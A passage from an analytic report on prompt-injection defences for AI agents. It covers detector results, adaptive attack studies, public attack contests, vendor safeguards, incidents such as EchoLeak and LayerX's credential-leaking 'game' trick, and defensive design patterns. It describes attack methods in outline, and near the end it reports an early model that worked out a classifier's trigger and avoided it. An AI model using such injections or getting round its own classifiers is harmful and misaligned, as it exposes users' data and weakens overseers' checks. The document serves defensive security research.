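| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

Of the four detectors that classify text, PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but the agent completed only about half as many tasks with it as without it. Many of the attacks that got past the detectors looked like routine business notes. A detector could not flag them without also flagging many genuine notes, and PIGuard may have done better partly because it flagged genuine notes too.

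Nasr and colleagues report that attack success rates against prompt-level defences rose from as little as 1% in static tests to over 95% in adaptive ones. The 1% figure comes only from spotlighting on Meta-SecAlign, a model whose training alone held the static attack to 5%. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the static rates were already worrying.

Training-based defences did no better than prompting. The adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time against Meta-SecAlign when it was the only defence. A separate attack that learned by trial and error succeeded every time against StruQ. DataSentinel, which plants a secret key to detect hijacking, did not stop an attacker from switching the model to a different task. The model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

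MELON's design relied on the attacker not knowing the neutral request used in the masked run. On Llama 3.3 70B, an attacking program succeeded 76% of the time with no knowledge of MELON and 95% of the time with a full description of the defence.

The defences did better with GPT-5 Mini. The static attack never worked on this model, even with no defence, so a static test could not have shown whether a filter helped. The adaptive attack succeeded 75% of the time with no defence, 56% with Model Armor, 49% with PIGuard and 47% with spotlighting. These reductions are substantial and count against Nasr and colleagues' general statement that prompt-level defences add no robustness. They believe that a larger budget would raise the rates on GPT-5 Mini too, but did not test this.

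The researchers also held a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people attacked agents in 40 challenges. The organisers did not tell participants which defence, if any, was in place, but let them watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. Together they beat every challenge, with 265 successful attacks against spotlighting, 178 against the repeated request and 69 against MELON. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, the program succeeded in 69%, the best individual in 75%, and the participants as a group in all of them.

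In the MELON challenge, 11.1% of submissions against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded without the defence, but only 0.4% succeeded with it. Spotlighting showed no such benefit, and on four of six models a larger share of submissions succeeded with it than without it. These comparisons are rough because participants chose where to spend their effort, but MELON seems to have made this attack harder.

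### The objection that the attackers had too much help

A developer could fairly object that these tests gave the attacker unusual advantages. The search program received the detector's verdict and confidence score after each attempt. Someone who sends a hostile email to a stranger normally learns neither, and may not find out whether the stranger's assistant read it. The program could also try hundreds of times without anyone blocking its account.

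Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether a defence works at all, not how much effort it takes to break. Computer security usually assumes an attacker who knows the design and has ample computing power. Nasr and colleagues accept that some systems are secure because breaking them would take more computation than anyone has, but they don't count a filter as secure in this way if a cluster of ordinary processors can defeat it in a day.

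The complaint about budgets matters little here, because the median number of queries needed for a first success was between 21 and 46 across the four detectors. The complaint about feedback is stronger. Attackers can get scores from Protect AI's detector, Prompt Guard and PIGuard by running their own copies, but Model Armor is proprietary, and a hosted assistant may reveal very little. The human participants had no confidence scores, but they too could watch every step the agent took. The 90% figures are therefore good evidence that a determined attacker can get past these filters, but a poor estimate of the share of everyday attacks that would. Nasr and colleagues consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

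### LLMail-Inject: a contest with less feedback

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that put participants closer to a real attacker's position. They sent emails to a simulated assistant and tried to make it send an unauthorised message to an address the organisers had set. They knew which defence they faced and how it worked, but not the system prompt, the exact spotlighting markers or the name of the email tool. They couldn't read the assistant's answers, but the organisers told them which stages of each attack had succeeded. They could try as often as they liked.

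Over two phases between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 people made 461,640 submissions. In the first phase, fewer than 1% of submissions succeeded, which required getting the assistant to retrieve the email, avoiding detection and triggering the right message. Much of that low rate was due to the detectors, which flagged about 21,400 of the roughly 24,400 submissions that made the assistant produce exactly the message the attacker wanted. Emails that avoided detection were also much less likely to trigger the tool, which suggests that wording mild enough to pass a filter often fails to change the model's behaviour.

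The success rate per submission depends on how persistently people retry, so Abdelnabi and colleagues also counted the share of teams that eventually succeeded. The table gives this share for the first-phase task in which teams had to use an email to steal a figure from another message, with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant's model. The next column averages over all tasks and both models in the first phase. For the last column, the researchers ran each detector on the 25,323 first-phase submissions that had triggered the email tool, whichever defence they had originally faced.

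| Defence | Teams that succeeded | Average submissions before first success | Attacks flagged in the later test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shields | 60% | 89 | 60.4% |
| Spotlighting | 53% | not reported | not applicable |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 | 76.1% |
| Prompted language model as judge | 32% | 506 | 99.4% |
| All of them together | 17% | not reported | 99.8%, detectors only |

The judge flagged 99.4% of the attacks in the later test, but almost a third of the teams had beaten it in the contest. These results are compatible because most of the attacks in the later test had targeted other defences, which made it a static test for the judge, and because a team in the contest needed to get only one email through. Beating the judge still took more than five times as many submissions as beating Prompt Shields.

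For the second phase, the organisers updated the detectors, rewrote the judge's prompt, added defensive instructions and blocked close paraphrases of earlier attacks. Nobody then beat the full set of defences on GPT-4o-mini. The organisers made these changes all at once, so it is unclear which ones mattered, and the phase lasted only five weeks. Still, this is the best result in these tests for a combination of imperfect filters against attackers who knew what defences they faced.

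The collected emails also worked against models that had done well on other benchmarks. Without further adaptation, they succeeded 58% of the time against GPT-4o, 47% against GPT-5 mini, 32% against Meta-SecAlign and 22.8% against GPT-5 with extensive reasoning. On earlier agent benchmarks, attacks had succeeded against GPT-5 at most 0.2% of the time. In a later experiment, GPT-5.4 wrote 500 new attacks based on the techniques in the collection. Of these, 18% worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 2% on GPT-5.2, with no revision after failures.

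### How repeated attempts add up

An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$P(k) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

The term $(1-p)^k$ is the chance that every attempt fails. A success rate of 1% per attempt gives about a 10% chance of at least one success over ten attempts and 63% over a hundred.

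Published results for Claude Opus 4.5 provide a check on the formula. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks in a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. Rival models reached rates as high as 92%. VentureBeat gives the same figures for Opus 4.5 but attributes them to coding tasks attacked by Gray Swan's automated system, so the exact setting is uncertain. With $p = 0.047$, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts, which is roughly right, and 99% for a hundred, which is far too high.

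The formula goes wrong because it treats every case as equally vulnerable. In practice, the model may resist some attacks almost completely and give way to others quickly. Later attempts are then concentrated on the difficult cases, where they achieve less. Mathematically, if $p$ varies from case to case and attempts within each case are independent, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[1-(1-p)^k\big] \;\le\; 1-\big(1-\mathbb{E}[p]\big)^k$$

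so putting the average rate into the formula can only overstate the result. Suppose the attack never works in 37% of cases and works 7.5% of the time in the rest. The average rate is then 4.7%, and the chance of success is 34% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred, almost exactly the published figures. Other mixtures could fit about as well, so this doesn't establish that 37% of cases were safe.

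The formula can also underestimate the attacker's chance of success, because an attacker who learns from each failure raises $p$ over time, as the adaptive attacks on Gemini and AgentDojo did. A single-attempt rate is therefore a poor summary of risk, and anyone reporting one should state how many attempts the attacker had and whether they could learn from them.

### Results from 2026

Gray Swan also runs a public contest, which *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses. In the contest's first edition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to cause a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

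The contest gave attackers a lot of information, including the full conversation before the attack and the exact action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Successes accumulated at a roughly steady pace, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas, but they were unevenly spread across scenarios. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios. If the roughly 12,000 attempts against it had been evenly divided among the scenarios and equally likely to work, the formula would predict successes in about 30.

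Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5, the strongest model, worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks collected against Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. One family of nearly identical texts succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker can therefore develop attacks on one model and use them on another, which undermines any defence that depends on limiting attempts against the target.

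Newer models resist much better. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), a July post, gives success rates within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's indirect injection benchmark:

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
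| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

The single-attempt rates were 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. The formula predicts from these rates that they would reach 3.0% and 7.2% within 15 attempts, again somewhat more than the measured rates.

A low attack success rate on one benchmark doesn't guarantee a low rate on another. In a different test, without added safeguards and with extended reasoning turned on, Anthropic reports attack success rates of 0.93% for Sonnet 5, 3.7% for Opus 5, 29.7% for Mythos 5 and 31.5% for Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 was second best in Gray Swan's test but did badly in this one, while Sonnet 5 went from fourth place to first.

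The kind of task matters as much. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the success rate rose to 78.6% when attackers had 200 attempts. Added safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%, a modest gain against an attacker who can try that many times.

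Gray Swan has repeated its contest with new scenarios because models and their developers adapt to old ones. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, lists rounds up to August 2026. It also describes a three-week public bounty for indirect injections that work on agents in software that companies deploy, where an attack must get past the product's safeguards as well as the model.

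## What deployed products do and how they have fared

Deployed products run several defences together, whereas researchers usually test one defence with one model. The company selling the product decides what each defence examines and what happens when it flags something. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have publicly described their layers of defences. Anthropic has published the most figures, so much of the evidence on how well these layers work together comes from one company testing its own product.

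### Microsoft Copilot

Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, can read emails, documents and web pages with its user's access rights. In July 2025, Microsoft said that indirect injection was one of the most widely used techniques in the AI vulnerabilities reported to it. The company words its system prompts to make injection harder, marks outside text with spotlighting and scans it with Prompt Shields.

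When Prompt Shields flags text, the application has to block the prompt or take some other defensive action. Microsoft doesn't say which of these Copilot does, and it gives no detection rate or false positive rate for the product.

Microsoft expects some injections to get past these layers, so it also limits what a successful one can do. A company that uses Copilot can label sensitive files and stop the assistant from summarising them. After the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that planted text could leak data through images, Microsoft blocked that route outright. It then blocked similar routes, such as certain untrusted links, and none of these blocks depends on recognising the attack.

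### ChatGPT and the Atlas browser

OpenAI puts less weight on filtering incoming text and credits the model's safety training with stopping most of the attacks the company knows of. It backs this up with Safe Url, a check on outgoing data that either asks the user to confirm a transmission or blocks it. The check also covers page visits and bookmarks in Atlas, OpenAI's browser, and searches and page visits in Deep Research, its tool for long research tasks. Small applications that ChatGPT builds or uses run in a sandbox, a closed environment that detects unexpected communication and asks the user for consent.

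OpenAI lists no filter on incoming pages or emails among these measures, which fits its view that such filters usually miss fully developed attacks. But a check on outgoing data can't protect a user from a false summary, because no data leaves the conversation. OpenAI says the model rarely follows an attacker's instructions, but it hasn't published a rate.

### Gemini and Chrome

Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini left out the safeguards in Google's products, which the company described in a June 2025 post on its security blog. When Gemini works with a user's emails and files, classifiers look for malicious instructions and filter out what they flag. The application also surrounds the retrieved text with reminders to the model to keep to the user's task. It doesn't load external images, it removes suspicious links, and it asks the user to confirm certain actions, such as deleting a calendar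 event. It can also notify users when one of these safeguards has stopped something.

In December 2025, Google described further layers of defence for the version of Gemini that acts inside the Chrome browser. A second model checks each action the main model proposes and can veto it if it doesn't serve the user's goal. Like the strongest defence in the Gemini 2.0 tests, the second model judges the action without receiving the untrusted text. A classifier also scans pages for injections while the main model works, and Chrome asks the user before steps such as a purchase or a payment. Neither post gave attack success rates.

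### Claude in Chrome

Claude in Chrome is a browser extension that reads pages, clicks links and fills in forms, using the accounts the user is already logged in to. Anthropic began a pilot with 1,000 subscribers in August 2025, widened access during a beta, and declared it generally available on every paid plan a year after the pilot began.

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes three layers of defence. The first is training on a library of attacks collected from automated attackers, outside red-teamers and monitoring of real use. When a new attack works on a current model, Anthropic adds it to the library and uses it to improve later models and the filters.

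The second layer consists of probes that scan tool results, such as the contents of a web page or an email. When a probe flags something, the application leaves the text in place but warns Claude to treat it with suspicion and, if necessary, to check with the user before acting.

The third layer is a classifier that compares each action with the user's original request before the action runs, and blocks actions that don't match. Anthropic calls the combination of the probes and this classifier "auto mode".

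The classifier now does some of the checking that users used to do. During the pilot, the extension asked for approval before high-risk actions unless the user had chosen an experimental autonomous mode. Anthropic's current help page, *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, lists automatic approval as the default in the extension's side panel. Claude still asks before certain steps, such as downloading a file or entering sensitive information, and users can go back to approving every action. The pilot also blocked financial sites, whereas the current version asks for permission to open them. It still blocks adult sites and known sources of pirated content.

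The action check reduces the user's privacy because it can use the latest screenshot of their tab, and Anthropic can keep a copy in its record of the check.

Anthropic's filters on users' own requests are separate from these layers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards on Fable 5 triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch, including some harmless sessions. Anthropic gives no such figure for the probes meant to detect injections.

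### One year of browser figures

Anthropic has published attack success rates for its browser product several times. The percentages in the table are shares of attempts or test cases, not of users attacked.

| Published | Model | Attacks | Without the safeguards | With the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Not stated | 123 cases in 29 scenarios | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | Automated attacker, 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
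| May 2026 | Opus 4.8, extended thinking | Red-teamers' attacks in 129 environments, 10 attempts each | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | Opus 5, extended thinking | 129 environments, 10 attempts each | 3.7% | 0% |
| August 2026 | Opus 4.5, extended thinking | Red-teamers' attacks | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| August 2026 | Opus 5, adaptive thinking | Red-teamers' attacks | 3.8% | 0% |

The rows do not form a single trend, because Anthropic changed the attacks, the models and the surrounding software along the way.

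In August 2025, Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reported tests in autonomous mode. In one, an email that seemed to come from the user's employer asked for emails to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene", and Claude deleted them without asking. New safeguards stopped this attack. They combined a revised system prompt with blocks on some kinds of website, and Anthropic had also begun to test classifiers. Anthropic reported only the safeguards' combined effect. On four separate browser-specific attack types, such as those using form fields that people can't see, the success rate fell from 35.7% to zero.

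Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that releasing such a product without complete protection could be a good idea.

The next test, in November 2025, used an automated attacker that tried and combined techniques known to work. Anthropic counted only the attacks that the model encountered. Its chart gave a success rate of 1.4% against Opus 4.5, which its summary rounded to 1%. This is the rate per attempt, and the attacker had 100 attempts in each environment, so the share of environments with at least one successful attack may have been much higher.

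The test also included the older safeguards from the pilot, which had roughly halved the attack success rate in August. Against the new attacker, they reduced it only from 13.8% to 10.8% for Sonnet 4.5 and from 8.0% to 7.6% for Opus 4.5.

**May 2026.** Attacks had almost never succeeded against Opus 4.8 on the earlier browser test, so Anthropic had professional red-teamers develop harder ones. Without safeguards, these succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 40.0% against the previous model, Opus 4.7. The rise from the earlier test therefore doesn't mean that Opus 4.8 had become easier to attack. With safeguards, its rate was 0.5% with extended thinking and zero without it. With extended thinking, at least one of the ten attempts succeeded in 62.8% of the environments without safeguards and in 3.9% with them.

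The red-teamers developed these attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then ran them on the other models. Anthropic acknowledges that the attacks may miss weaknesses specific to Opus 4.8.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 reported that no attack succeeded in any of the 129 environments with auto mode on. The unprotected results for Opus 4.8 are identical to those from May, so the attacks were probably the same. Anthropic describes the evaluation as adaptive, but if the attacks predate Opus 5, nobody revised them against that model or its filters, which makes the evaluation closer to a static test.

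Zero successes also leave some statistical uncertainty. If the 129 environments were a random sample of those an attacker might use, the true share in which an attack works could still be as high as

$$1 - 0.05^{1/129} \approx 2.3\%$$

at the usual 95% confidence level. Real attackers don't choose at random, so even this limit isn't a guarantee. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* has a bolder headline than the data support, although the article does explain that the zero depends on auto mode.

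For the general release in August 2026, Anthropic retired its original browser test because no attack in it succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even without probes or classifiers. It reported results on the red-teamers' attacks instead. With probes and the action classifier, none of these attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Mythos 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and rated the scenarios low in severity. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so the difference between them may be due to chance.

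These results are not comparable with those from November 2025 because Anthropic had turned on extended thinking, replaced the model that graded the attacks, and added a manual review of successful attacks.

### What the models contributed and what the filters contributed

The retired test gives the clearest evidence that the models themselves improved. Without filters, its attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 and never against later models, though changes in the test conditions may explain part of that drop. In a single evaluation using harder attacks, the success rate was 17.6% against unprotected Opus 4.5 and 3.8% against unprotected Opus 5. Training against injection probably explains a large part of this difference, but the two models also differ in other ways.

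For some models, the filters stopped most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. In the July test, auto mode reduced the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.08% (one success in 1,290 attempts). Against Mythos 5, it reduced the rate from 29.7% to zero. Sonnet 5 had a rate of only 0.93% without any filter, so there were few successful attacks for auto mode to prevent.

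The August results for Opus 4.5 show why a filter's score on one test may not predict how well it stops other attacks. In November 2025, Anthropic's newest safeguards had cut the success rate of attacks on the model by more than four-fifths, from 8.0% to 1.4%. Against the red-teamers' attacks, the strongest safeguards from that month cut it by only about a twentieth, from 17.6% to 16.7%.

Later safeguards did much better against the red-teamers' attacks. Anthropic kept the 129 environments out of the models' training, but it doesn't say whether it trained the probes on other attacks by the same people. If it did, some of the improvement may not carry over to attackers with a different style.

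Anthropic doesn't report the probes and the action classifier separately for the July browser test. It did test probes alone in two other settings, against an automated attacker with 200 attempts per scenario:

| Setting and model, extended thinking on | Successful attempts, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios breached, no probes | Scenarios breached, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
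| Coding, Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Coding, Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 23 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Coding, Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.41% | 8 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Graphical interface, Opus 5 | 0.54% | 0.25% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Graphical interface, Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 5.11% | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |

The probes made single attempts less likely to succeed, sometimes by a lot, but in the graphical interface a persistent attacker broke into about as many scenarios as without them. The small increases for Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 are probably noise. So the action classifier may provide much of the protection in the browser, although the attacks and settings differ too much to be sure.

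The same kind of safeguard also works better on some models than on others. In the May browser test, it cut the rate by 98% for Opus 4.8 but only by about 53% for Sonnet 4.6, from 50.7% to 23.6%. This may be because each probe depends on the activations of the model it monitors, or because some models respond less to warnings.

Anthropic points out that an attack has to defeat both parts of auto mode, one that checks incoming data and one that checks outgoing actions. Having both helps only to the extent that they miss different attacks. Suppose each misses 10% of attacks. If their errors are unrelated, 1% of attacks get past both, but if they miss the same attacks, for example because the same plausible emails mislead both, 10% do.

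### What the figures leave out

Protecting against dangerous requests can weaken protection against browser attacks. When Anthropic's filters for dangerous requests flag a conversation with Opus 5, the application can switch to Opus 4.8. Without safeguards, browser attacks succeeded more than eight times as often against Opus 4.8 as against Opus 5. Auto mode nearly eliminates this difference in Anthropic's test, but a developer who uses the models without it would lack that protection.

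The published figures also include little about false alarms. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 is less likely than earlier models to mistake harmless content for an injection. With safeguards on, 2.09% of coding attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8, compared with 0.43% against Opus 4.7. Anthropic considers this a better balance between security and false alarms, but it has not published the false positive rate that outsiders would need to judge that claim.

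Anthropic has also removed a prompt-level defence from Claude Code, its programming agent. When it read a file, Claude Code used to add a reminder that the model should consider whether the contents were malicious. The company dropped the reminder after concluding that it no longer measurably improved security with any of its models.

A newer model can be better at resisting some kinds of deception and worse at resisting others. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 had the company's best result so far on Gray Swan's indirect injection benchmark. But in a broader audit of its behaviour, the model accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. The audit didn't test planted text, but some injections rely on such claims.

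Filters sometimes also have to withstand attempts by the model they protect to get around them. While monitoring its own use of Opus 5, Anthropic found that when a classifier wrongly blocked a code change, an early version of the model worked out what was triggering the classifier and avoided the trigger. Attempts to get around classifiers or network restrictions appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored, and the model was trying to finish the user's task. But an agent that tries to get around blocks weakens any filter on its actions.

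Comparisons between companies are harder still. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Anthropic's models ran without product safeguards, while other companies' models ran through their public services, which may have included such safeguards. The ranking therefore doesn't compare Claude in Chrome with Atlas or Gemini in Chrome.

### Incidents

In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider extract a user's data by sending an email, without the user clicking anything. The email got past Microsoft's injection classifier, and the rules meant to stop data from leaving through links and images had gaps. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said no customers had been affected.

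EchoLeak shows that deterministic defences can fail too. A rule that blocks one route for leaking data works every time on that route, but data can still leak by any route its designers overlooked.

*Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) describes how the security company LayerX tested six AI browsers and plugins, including OpenAI's Atlas, Anthropic's Claude extension and Perplexity's Comet. LayerX used a web page to persuade the agents that they were playing a game in which the usual rules didn't apply. All six then copied login credentials and sent them to the testers, and no other layer of defence stopped the transfer when the models' judgement failed. According to LayerX, OpenAI fixed the problem, Anthropic tried to fix it but failed, Perplexity closed the report without acting, and the other three companies didn't respond.

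LayerX used a harmless text file as the credentials and demonstrated one technique without measuring how often it worked. The test came less than a month after Anthropic reported a 0.5% attack success rate for Opus 4.8 with safeguards. Both results can be true, because a success rate describes only the attacks in the test set, and a new kind of attack can work on nearly every product until developers train against it. LayerX recommended that browsers ask for confirmation before an agent reads from a logged-in account. Anthropic has since made automatic approval the default in its side panel, with a classifier checking each action.

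Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, describes how four teams compromised AI agents within about ten days in July 2026. Their methods included hijacking Claude's browser extension and poisoning an agent's memory. Manifold Security found the browser extension flaw. Because the Claude extension did not check whether a click was real, another extension in the same browser could imitate a user's click and start one of Claude's built-in tasks, which could then read the user's email, documents and calendar.

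The remedy for this flaw is ordinary software security: the extension should verify where a command came from. A better text filter would not have fixed it, because the command appeared to come from the user and didn't have to contain any hostile text. Manifold rated the flaw high severity by default and critical for people who let Claude act without asking, since the extension could then read their data unnoticed.

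### Planted instructions on the open web

Researchers carried out most of the attacks described above, but criminals have started to plant instructions too. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found. In one, a site that looked like a software library's documentation told coding agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, and directed the payment to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. In the other, a site imitating DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, told agents to treat it as the real DeBank site and rank it first.

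The attackers had pushed both sites up in search results so that agents would find them, and put the instructions in parts of the page that people don't see. The first site also tried to cheat human programmers.

Zscaler ran its own agent on these sites with 26 models. Four made the payment, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini. In the second case, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the fake site to be legitimate when they had nothing to compare it with, but no model did when Zscaler also provided the real site. The fake page was the same in both conditions, so this result supports giving a filter or a model more context.

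These attackers were far less sophisticated than the ones in adaptive tests. They wrote one text for any agent that visited, and the first campaign asked for a small sum. There is no sign in the account that they revised the text to get past a particular product's filter. A filter that strips hidden text could have removed the instructions. Against this kind of attacker, a static test is a reasonable guide to how well a filter will work, and an imperfect detector can prevent losses.

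The sample is biased towards such attackers, though. Web scans can find public pages that address every AI agent, but not an email sent only to one company's assistant. If such an email works, the victim may never learn that it caused the leak. Findings from the open web are therefore better evidence of mass fraud than of targeted data theft.

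## What a filter counts for in a security analysis

A filter that stops crude mass fraud can still miss a carefully written email to one company. Anyone judging a product's safety therefore needs to know how often its filters fail and what an attacker can do when they do.

### Probabilistic and deterministic defences

Microsoft groups its defences against indirect injection by whether they prevent an injection, detect it or limit its impact. Each group can include both probabilistic defences, which only make an attack less likely to succeed, and deterministic ones, which rule out a particular attack whatever the model does. Hardened system prompts, spotlighting and Prompt Shields are probabilistic, while access permissions and a block on a known route for leaking data are deterministic.

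Whether a defence counts as probabilistic depends on what it guarantees, not on whether it behaves randomly. A word list gives the same answer every time, but an attacker can still find wording that it lets through. A filter that deletes non-printing characters guarantees that those characters never reach the model, but not that the remaining text is harmless. Filters that classify text as an attack or not are therefore probabilistic defences, even if their code is predictable.

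Microsoft counts an injection as a vulnerability only if it has a security impact. Developers put text into a model's input to influence the output, so influence alone can't count as a flaw. The product has a vulnerability if a planted line can make the assistant forward the inbox, but not if the line only makes an email summary rhyme, which harms nobody. Microsoft compares this approach to protections in ordinary software that assume some memory bugs will remain and stop attackers from exploiting them.

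Under this rule, an attack that gets past the filter is not automatically a security failure, and a high detection rate doesn't rule out a serious outcome. The rule is harder to apply to false summaries. A user who makes a bad payment because of a slanted summary is harmed, even though the assistant leaked nothing and took no action.

### Sources and sinks

OpenAI uses source-sink analysis, a method from traditional software security. In this analysis, an attack needs both a source, which is a way for an attacker to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party.

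For the email assistant, the source is any message that a stranger can send. The sinks include the tool that sends mail, and the links and images that can carry data out. The chance that a hostile email causes harm is

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{reaches model}) \times P(\text{obeys} \mid \text{reaches model}) \times P(\text{action completes} \mid \text{obeys})$$

A filter lowers the chance that hostile text reaches the model, and training and spotlighting lower the chance that the model obeys it. Suppose the filter misses 10% of hostile emails, the model obeys 5% of those, and nothing stops the resulting action. Then 0.5% of hostile emails succeed, and an attacker who sends 200 can expect one success. If the assistant has no permission to send mail, the chance of the action going through is zero for that sink, regardless of the other two factors. The attacker can still try links and images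 until the developer blocks those too.

OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The worker's employer expects some customers to deceive the worker, so it limits the size of refunds as well as setting rules. Safe Url, OpenAI's check on outgoing data, applies the same idea to information that the agent learned in the conversation. If it blocks a transmission, the application prompts the agent to find another way to do the task. The check doesn't have to judge whether an email was hostile, but it can only stop transmissions that it recognises.

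User confirmation also restricts the sink. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) examines it for an email and calendar assistant. Reviewing a message is easy on a desktop computer but much harder through a voice interface. Skipping the review for messages that stay inside the company is risky, because a planted instruction could have the assistant ask a colleague to approve a security-sensitive action. Even a careful user may miss data hidden in non-printing characters.

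A related rule, which Red Hat credits to Tim Kellogg, labels each tool or agent by whether it takes untrusted input, has access to sensitive systems, and can change things or send data out. No tool or agent may have all three labels. An assistant that reads strangers' emails, searches the inbox and sends replies breaks this rule, and putting a filter in front of it doesn't remove any of the labels.

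Source-sink analysis is less useful against jailbreaks. When a user wants forbidden text, the sink is the answer itself, which can't be removed from a chatbot. Defence against jailbreaks therefore depends more on filtering prompts and replies than defence against planted instructions does.

### Whether several filters add up

Developers often justify an imperfect filter as one layer among several. The chance that three filters all miss an attack is

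$$P(\text{all miss}) = P(M_1)\,P(M_2 \mid M_1)\,P(M_3 \mid M_1, M_2)$$

where $M_1$ means that the first filter misses it, and so on. For filters that each miss 10% of attacks, the result ranges from $0.1^3$, or 0.1%, if their errors are independent to 10% if they all fail on the same attacks.

Even a small overlap in the attacks that filters miss makes the calculation wrong by a large factor. Suppose three filters each miss 10% of attacks, and 5% of attacks, perhaps those that look like routine business, get past all three. If errors on the remaining attacks are independent, the three filters together miss just over 5% of attacks, about 50 times the 0.1% they would miss if all their errors were independent.

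In *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) tested three layers of defence separately and together. The first screened the user's message, the second scanned retrieved documents and labelled their source, and the third checked the reply. Without any defence, 71.4% of attacks succeeded, averaged over three models. The layers cut this to 44.2%, 51.8% and 38.6% respectively when used alone, and to 11.3% when used together. The combined result is better than the roughly 17% expected if each layer had stopped the same share of attacks regardless of the others.

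This is favourable evidence for layers that examine different things. The combined reduction was 60.1 percentage points, while the separate reductions add up to 79.6, so the paper overstates the result when it says the combined effect exceeds the sum of the individual ones. The attacks were also static. The dataset included reworded copies of many of them, so the test set may have contained close variants of attacks that the first layer's classifier was trained on.

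Filters that scan the same text are more likely to miss the same attacks. In the LLMail-Inject contest, the organisers ran three detectors on the same set of successful attack emails, and the detectors missed 39.6%, 23.9% and 0.6% of them. Overall, 0.2% of the emails got past all three, compared with about 0.06% if the detectors' errors had been independent and 0.6% if they had overlapped completely.

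The results for the contest's teams also suggest that the defences don't fail independently. Multiplying the shares of teams that beat each of four defences gives 4.5%, but 17% beat all four at once. Part of that gap probably reflects skill, since a good team is more likely to beat any defence.

Extra layers help, especially if they examine different parts of the process, but multiplying their miss rates together overstates the benefit. It is likely to overstate it by more when attackers adapt, because they search for text that every layer misses.

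### Six patterns that limit what planted text can do

Some designs assume that planted text will mislead the model, so they limit what the model can do afterwards. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns based on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action. The table gives the main guarantee and drawback of each pattern.

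| Pattern | What the application does | What it guarantees | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Text in the results can't influence the model | The model can't summarise or reason about what it fetches |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading untrusted text | Planted text can't add a tool call | Tasks where the next step depends on what a tool returns |
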